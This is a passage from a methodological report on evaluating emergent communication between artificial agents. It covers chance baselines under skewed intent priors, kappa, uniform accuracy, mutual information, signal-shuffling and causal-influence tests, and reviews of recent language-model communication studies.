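| Each equally often | 0.10 | 0.10 |

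When every intent counts equally, all blind strategies score 1/N. Sevestre and Dupoux, whose objects had attributes with ten possible values, report a chance level of 0.1 from randomly generated messages. This is correct if the test counts every object equally, but if the objects came from the training prior, always naming the most common value would score 0.34. Within their frequency groups, that strategy would get 20% of the values right for common objects, which have only the five most common values, and none for rare ones. Their agents scored at least 0.94, so the choice of baseline doesn't affect their conclusions, but it would matter for a score of 0.3.

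A receiver often has other information, such as a list of candidates. The experimenter then has to find the best blind answer in each situation c that the receiver can see:

b = Σ (over situations c) of the largest P(k and c) for any intent k.

If an experimenter makes all five targets equally common in a discrimination game but still draws the distractor in proportion to the Zipf prior, the distractor will usually be the more common candidate under that prior. A receiver that always picks the rarer candidate is then right 65% of the time. One that learned in training to pick the more common candidate would score only 35%, though it could learn to pick the rarer one if it keeps learning during the test.

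If the score is the probability a receiver assigns to the right intent, the experimenter should compare it with two baselines. Under the five-intent prior, the majority-class strategy, which always guesses the most common intent, scores 0.44, and prior matching scores 0.28. A score between the two is evidence that the receiver does more than match the prior, but not that it does better than the majority-class strategy.

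### Training a receiver without signals

A calculated baseline covers only the clues the experimenter has thought of. A trained system can find others. For example, Cirik and colleagues' system identified objects in photographs without reading the descriptions. The blind receiver should have the same architecture, training objective and number of rounds as the real one, but receive a constant in place of the signal. If it beats the calculated baseline by more than chance variation, it is using a clue the calculation missed. If it scores lower, it may have learned prior matching or needed more training.

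Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, recommend training agents from scratch with and without a channel. Removing the signals from a trained pair isn't a substitute because, as they point out, neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. A receiver that has never seen a blank message may fail on one even if the messages it usually gets contain nothing useful.

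*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) relies on the weaker test. Its agents coordinated on a six-by-six grid, and the experimenters then replaced every message with 0. Success fell from 89.4% to 88.6%, and from 31.89% to 30.26% in a version where agents could see only part of the grid. The paper takes this as confirmation that the agents actively use the messages. But unfamiliar input or chance might explain such small drops. Detecting a drop from 89.4% to 88.6% with 80% probability would take about 24,000 independent episodes per condition.

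Lowe and colleagues consider task success an adequate measure in referential games, where agents only send and interpret signals. They reason that success can rise only if the sender signals better or the receiver understands better. Under a skewed prior, however, a receiver's accuracy on five intents can rise from 0.20 to 0.44 just because it learns which intent is most common.

### Two pairs that different measures rank differently

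Suppose two pairs of agents play a reconstruction game with the five-intent Zipf prior. Pair B (binary) uses one signal for the most common intent and a second signal for the other four. Its receiver interprets the second signal as the second most common intent. Pair D (detailed) uses a separate signal for each of the three rarest intents and one shared signal for the two most common. Its receiver always interprets the shared signal as the second most common intent.

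| Measure | Always naming the most common intent | Pair B | Pair D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-weighted accuracy | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Share of possible gain | 0 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Uniform accuracy | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Information in the signals (bits) | 0 | 0.99 | 1.46 |

The first three measures favour pair B and the last two favour pair D.

The share of possible gain compares accuracy A with the blind baseline b:

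share of possible gain = (A − b) / (1 − b).

Pair B achieves 39% of the improvement that perfect communication would bring, and pair D achieves 22%. If there are too few signals for perfect communication, the highest possible accuracy should replace the 1 in the denominator. With only two signals, that maximum is 0.66, so pair B would have achieved all of the possible improvement.

Cohen's kappa has the same form but a different baseline:

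kappa = (A − e) / (1 − e), where e = Σ p(k) × q(k).

Here q(k) is how often the pair's receiver names intent k. The baseline e is the accuracy the receiver would have if it kept the same answer frequencies but answered without regard to the intent. Any receiver that ignores the signal therefore has an expected kappa of 0. This includes a receiver that uses prior matching, whose share of possible gain is −0.28.

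A pair can have a positive kappa and still do worse than guessing. If a receiver understands only the signals for the three rarest intents and otherwise names the third intent, its kappa is 0.24 but its share of possible gain is −0.17.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is closely related to kappa, ranks the two pairs in the opposite order, with 0.57 for pair B and 0.61 for pair D. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, notes that it favours systems that give some answers much more often than others. Pair D's receiver names the second intent in 66% of rounds, while pair B's receiver divides its answers more evenly between two intents. Neither coefficient is safe to use as the only measure.

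Uniform accuracy is recall averaged over all intents, where an intent's recall is the share of its rounds that the receiver gets right. Pair B has a recall of 1 for the two most common intents and 0 for the others, while pair D has a recall of 0 for the most common intent and 1 for the rest. Opitz compares uniform accuracy to betting at fair odds, where a correct answer pays more the rarer the intent. A receiver makes money on average only if its uniform accuracy is above 1/N. A receiver that always names the most common intent wins often, but the payouts are so small that it only breaks even.

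The last measure in the table is the mutual information between intents and signals, which is how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the intent:

I = Σ p(k, s) × log₂[p(k, s) / (p(k) × p(s))],

summed over every intent k and signal s. Before any signal, the uncertainty is 2.06 bits. Pair B's signals leave 1.08 bits on average and pair D's leave 0.60.

Mutual information doesn't depend on what the receiver does with the signals. If pair D's receiver took the shared signal to mean the most common intent, accuracy would rise from 0.56 to 0.78 while mutual information stayed at 1.46 bits. Pair D's signals are therefore more useful than pair B's, but its receiver interprets them less well. Pair B's receiver already makes the best use of the signals it gets.

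Estimates of mutual information also tend to be too high in small samples. With five intents, five signals and 100 rounds, signals unrelated to the intents will appear to carry about 0.1 bits. An experimenter can measure this error by shuffling the signals among the rounds and repeating the estimate.

Recall for each intent is the most useful result to publish, because readers can use it to calculate accuracy under any other prior, as long as the agents don't change. Pair B is more accurate than pair D only when the most common intent is more frequent than the three rarest combined. With a Zipf prior over five intents, this requires α above about 0.82. Chaabouni and colleagues measured exponents from 0.81 to 0.92 for words, so pair B's lead could disappear under a realistic prior.

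An average that weights intents equally can still hide uneven recall. Opitz re-examined a contest that used uniform accuracy to rank 37 systems that classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two winners had recalls ranging from 51% to 88%. The fifth-placed system had recalls between 64% and 70% and the highest frequency-weighted accuracy, and its uniform accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than the winners'. Opitz recommends publishing more than one measure, with formulas. Fewer than a quarter of 42 papers on similar contests gave a formula.

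### Should common intents count for more?

Frequency-weighted accuracy is the proportion of rounds that will succeed for users if each intent comes up as often as it did in the test. It is also the fairer measure for agents trained with a reward for each successful round, since neglecting rare intents may be a sensible response to that reward.

Uniform accuracy shows how much of the range of intents the agents cover. It doesn't change with the prior, so it allows a fair comparison between agents trained on skewed and uniform distributions. Opitz suggests giving such measures more weight when the frequencies in use are uncertain. However, uniform accuracy counts a failure on a rare intent as heavily as a failure on a common one.

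Frequency-weighted accuracy and uniform accuracy can each be high despite failures that would substantially lower the other. With 1,000 Zipf-distributed intents, agents can reach 95% frequency-weighted accuracy while failing on the 312 rarest. Chaabouni and colleagues tested each of 1,000 intents once and counted a run as successful if the networks got more than 99% right, so up to nine intents could fail. If these were the nine most common, 38% of rounds under the training prior would go wrong, compared with about 0.1% if they were the nine rarest. Failures are much more likely among the rare intents, because networks get far more practice with common ones, but uniform accuracy alone doesn't show which intents failed.

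Neither weighting accounts for how serious a mistake is. When some mistakes are worse than others, each intent's weight should be its frequency multiplied by its payoff.

Ordinary sampling also provides very little data on rare intents. In 10,000 rounds drawn from a Zipf prior over 1,000 intents, the rarest appears 1.3 times on average and has a 26% chance of not appearing at all. About 90 of the 1,000 intents will be missing from the test. Seeing the rarest intent 100 times would take about 750,000 rounds.

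A stratified test avoids this problem by fixing how often each intent appears. Testing all 1,000 intents 100 times each takes 100,000 rounds. Both kinds of accuracy then come from the same data:

frequency-weighted accuracy = Σ p(k) × recall(k)

uniform accuracy = Σ recall(k) / N.

If both agents always make their top choice and there is no noise, one test per intent is enough. Agents that sample their answers, as language models usually do, need repeated tests. When there are too many intents to test individually, the experimenter can group them by frequency and test each group equally often. In a discrimination game, some rounds should pair a rare target with rare distractors, because ordinary rounds seldom require the receiver to tell rare intents apart.

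### Does the receiver use the signals?

In a plain reconstruction game, a score reliably above the blind baseline is enough to show that the receiver uses the signals, because it has no other information about the current intent. Separate tests are useful when the score is near or below the baseline, or when the receiver has other clues.

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes another agent's behaviour. They trained two agents that, in each round, saw a new table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then chose actions. An agent's messages gave information about its own next action, which looked like communication, but they were about as informative (0.20 in both cases, with two actions) when the other agent received only random messages instead.

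The correlation arose because each agent used the same network layers to choose its action and its message. With separate networks, it fell to 0.03. Changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. Like the correlation, mutual information between intents and signals is evidence only of signalling.

Lowe and colleagues propose measuring listening by the causal influence of communication. The experimenter holds the situation fixed, changes the message and measures how much the probabilities of the receiver's actions change. Later definitions of listening vary. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts an agent as listening even if it disregards a message after processing it. By that standard, a receiver that always named the most common intent could be listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via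 Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) considers even Lowe and colleagues' version relatively weak and defines a further requirement, "positive listening with sensitivity".

A simple way to test listening is to shuffle the signals across rounds. This avoids unfamiliar inputs and keeps each signal's frequency the same. The table shows the expected result under the five-intent prior.

| Pair | Accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled signals |
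|---|---|---|
| Perfect signalling system | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Pair B | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Pair D | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Receiver that always names the most common intent | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The shuffled accuracy is the baseline e in Cohen's kappa, so it can't replace the blind baseline. All three pairs that communicate fall well below 0.44 when the signals are misleading. A pair could therefore score much better with its own signals than with shuffled ones and still do worse than guessing.

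Under a skewed prior, a shuffled signal often comes from a round with the same intent. This happens 28% of the time with the five-intent prior, so the perfect system still has 28% accuracy. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids such matches in one of its tasks by taking the substitute message only from a question with a different answer. With this restriction, a perfect system's accuracy would fall to 0. The study also tries messages of zeros, random messages with matched statistics, and the receiver's own messages to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message.

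*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) replaces messages with a silence symbol and tests mismatched pairs of agents. If the learned messages help with the original partner but barely help with a mismatched one, the benefit depends on a convention the original partners share. Replacing messages with silence is less disruptive than replacing them with zeros if the agents encountered silence during training.

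A drop in accuracy is stronger evidence that a receiver uses the information in a message than a change in its answers is. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) studies language models that receive help with multiple-choice questions. Giving the receiver a message about another question changed between 4% and 30% of its answers. Rotating the order of the options, with no message, changed between 7% and 75%. Repeating the original prompt reproduced every answer, so random variation between runs didn't cause these changes. A language model's answers can therefore change substantially for reasons unrelated to the information in a message about the question.

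Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate these effects for language models that exchange internal representations instead of text. They compare accuracy with no message, with a message about another question and with the right message:

total effect = (other message − no message) + (right message − other message).

The first term is the effect of receiving a message of that kind, and the second is the value of the message's specific content. In the five-intent game, with a blind-trained receiver used as the "no message" case, a perfect signalling system would have a total effect of +0.56, with −0.16 from the first term and +0.72 from the second.

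| Model and test | Total effect (percentage points) | From any message | From the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, harder mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |

In the first row, the messages seem to have no effect, although their content helps. In the third, more than half of the gain remains when the message is about the wrong question. The school-mathematics results come from only 100 and 60 questions, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. Zhang and Emu also replace the sender's message with one the receiver generates for itself using a similar amount of computation. This tests whether a second agent contributes anything, which a comparison with no message can't do.

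Another control is to replace the agents' messages with random signals. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models exchange lists of numbers before playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In single-round games, the models' actions depended on numbers the agents had produced, but not on random numbers presented in the same way. However, the messages had no consistent effect on cooperation across models, so responding to them didn't reliably help the agents coordinate.

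### What do studies of language models count as chance?

In Talebirad, Redman and colleagues' *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two copies of a language model invent signals for eight objects, and the receiver picks the target from four candidates. The study draws objects uniformly, so its chance baseline of 0.25 is correct. Agents that could see only their last 20 rounds reached 0.66 accuracy. Yet on average 75% of the objects shared their usual message with at least one other object, and the receiver relied on the candidate list to tell them apart.

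A candidate list can raise the receiver's score when objects share messages. If the eight objects share four messages in pairs, the receiver scores 0.79, because the other object with the same message is often not a candidate. If they share two messages in groups of four, it scores 0.49. In a reconstruction game, the receiver would score 0.50 and 0.25 with the same codes. So even a score far above a correct baseline doesn't mean that every intent has its own signal.

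If the targets followed a Zipf distribution and the distractors stayed uniform, a receiver that always picked the most common of the four candidates would score 0.52, so chance would no longer be 0.25.

*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization in a Referential Game* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) uses a stricter baseline. The sender describes a string of four letters in an invented alphabet, and the receiver chooses among eight strings, so chance is 0.125. But if the sender encodes each letter separately, repeated letters produce repeated parts of the message. A receiver could then score 0.589 by ruling out strings with a different pattern of repetition, without knowing what any part means.

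The best version of the system scored 0.906. Three weaker versions scored between 0.246 and 0.451, well above chance but below what the repetition strategy could achieve. If they were compared only with chance, they could seem to have partly learned the code.

The repetition strategy uses the message, so its score of 0.589 isn't a blind baseline in this report's sense. Scores should be compared with 0.589 to test whether the receiver has learned the code for individual letters, and with 0.125 to test whether the message conveys anything at all. Anand and colleagues call a score above 0.589 necessary but not sufficient evidence that the agents have acquired a code.

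In a harder game, the baseline was 0.056 and the best score with the original training method was 0.112, which is twice the baseline but only 6% of the possible gain over it. To find out why, Anand and colleagues gave the receiver the sender's encoding rule, and the receiver's accuracy rose from 0.060 to 0.968. The receiver could therefore apply the rule but had not learned it from play, which accuracy alone could not have shown.

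Experiments with models that already share a language need a different baseline, because the models can succeed without forming a new convention. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe abstract shapes to each other and compared them with pairs of people. The models succeeded in 95% of rounds and used very similar words. To test whether the similarity came from playing together, the researchers created artificial pairs by combining rounds from two separate games.

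The GPT-5 agents' wording overlapped as much in the artificial pairs as in the real ones. People's wording overlapped more in real pairs, and the difference grew over the game. The GPT-5 agents were communicating, but their shared wording seems to have come from the model's existing tendencies rather than from anything the partners worked out together. Wang and colleagues matched the rounds by target and by position in the game. With skewed intents, matching by target would be essential, because speakers who often describe the same common shape will use many of the same words even if they have never been paired.
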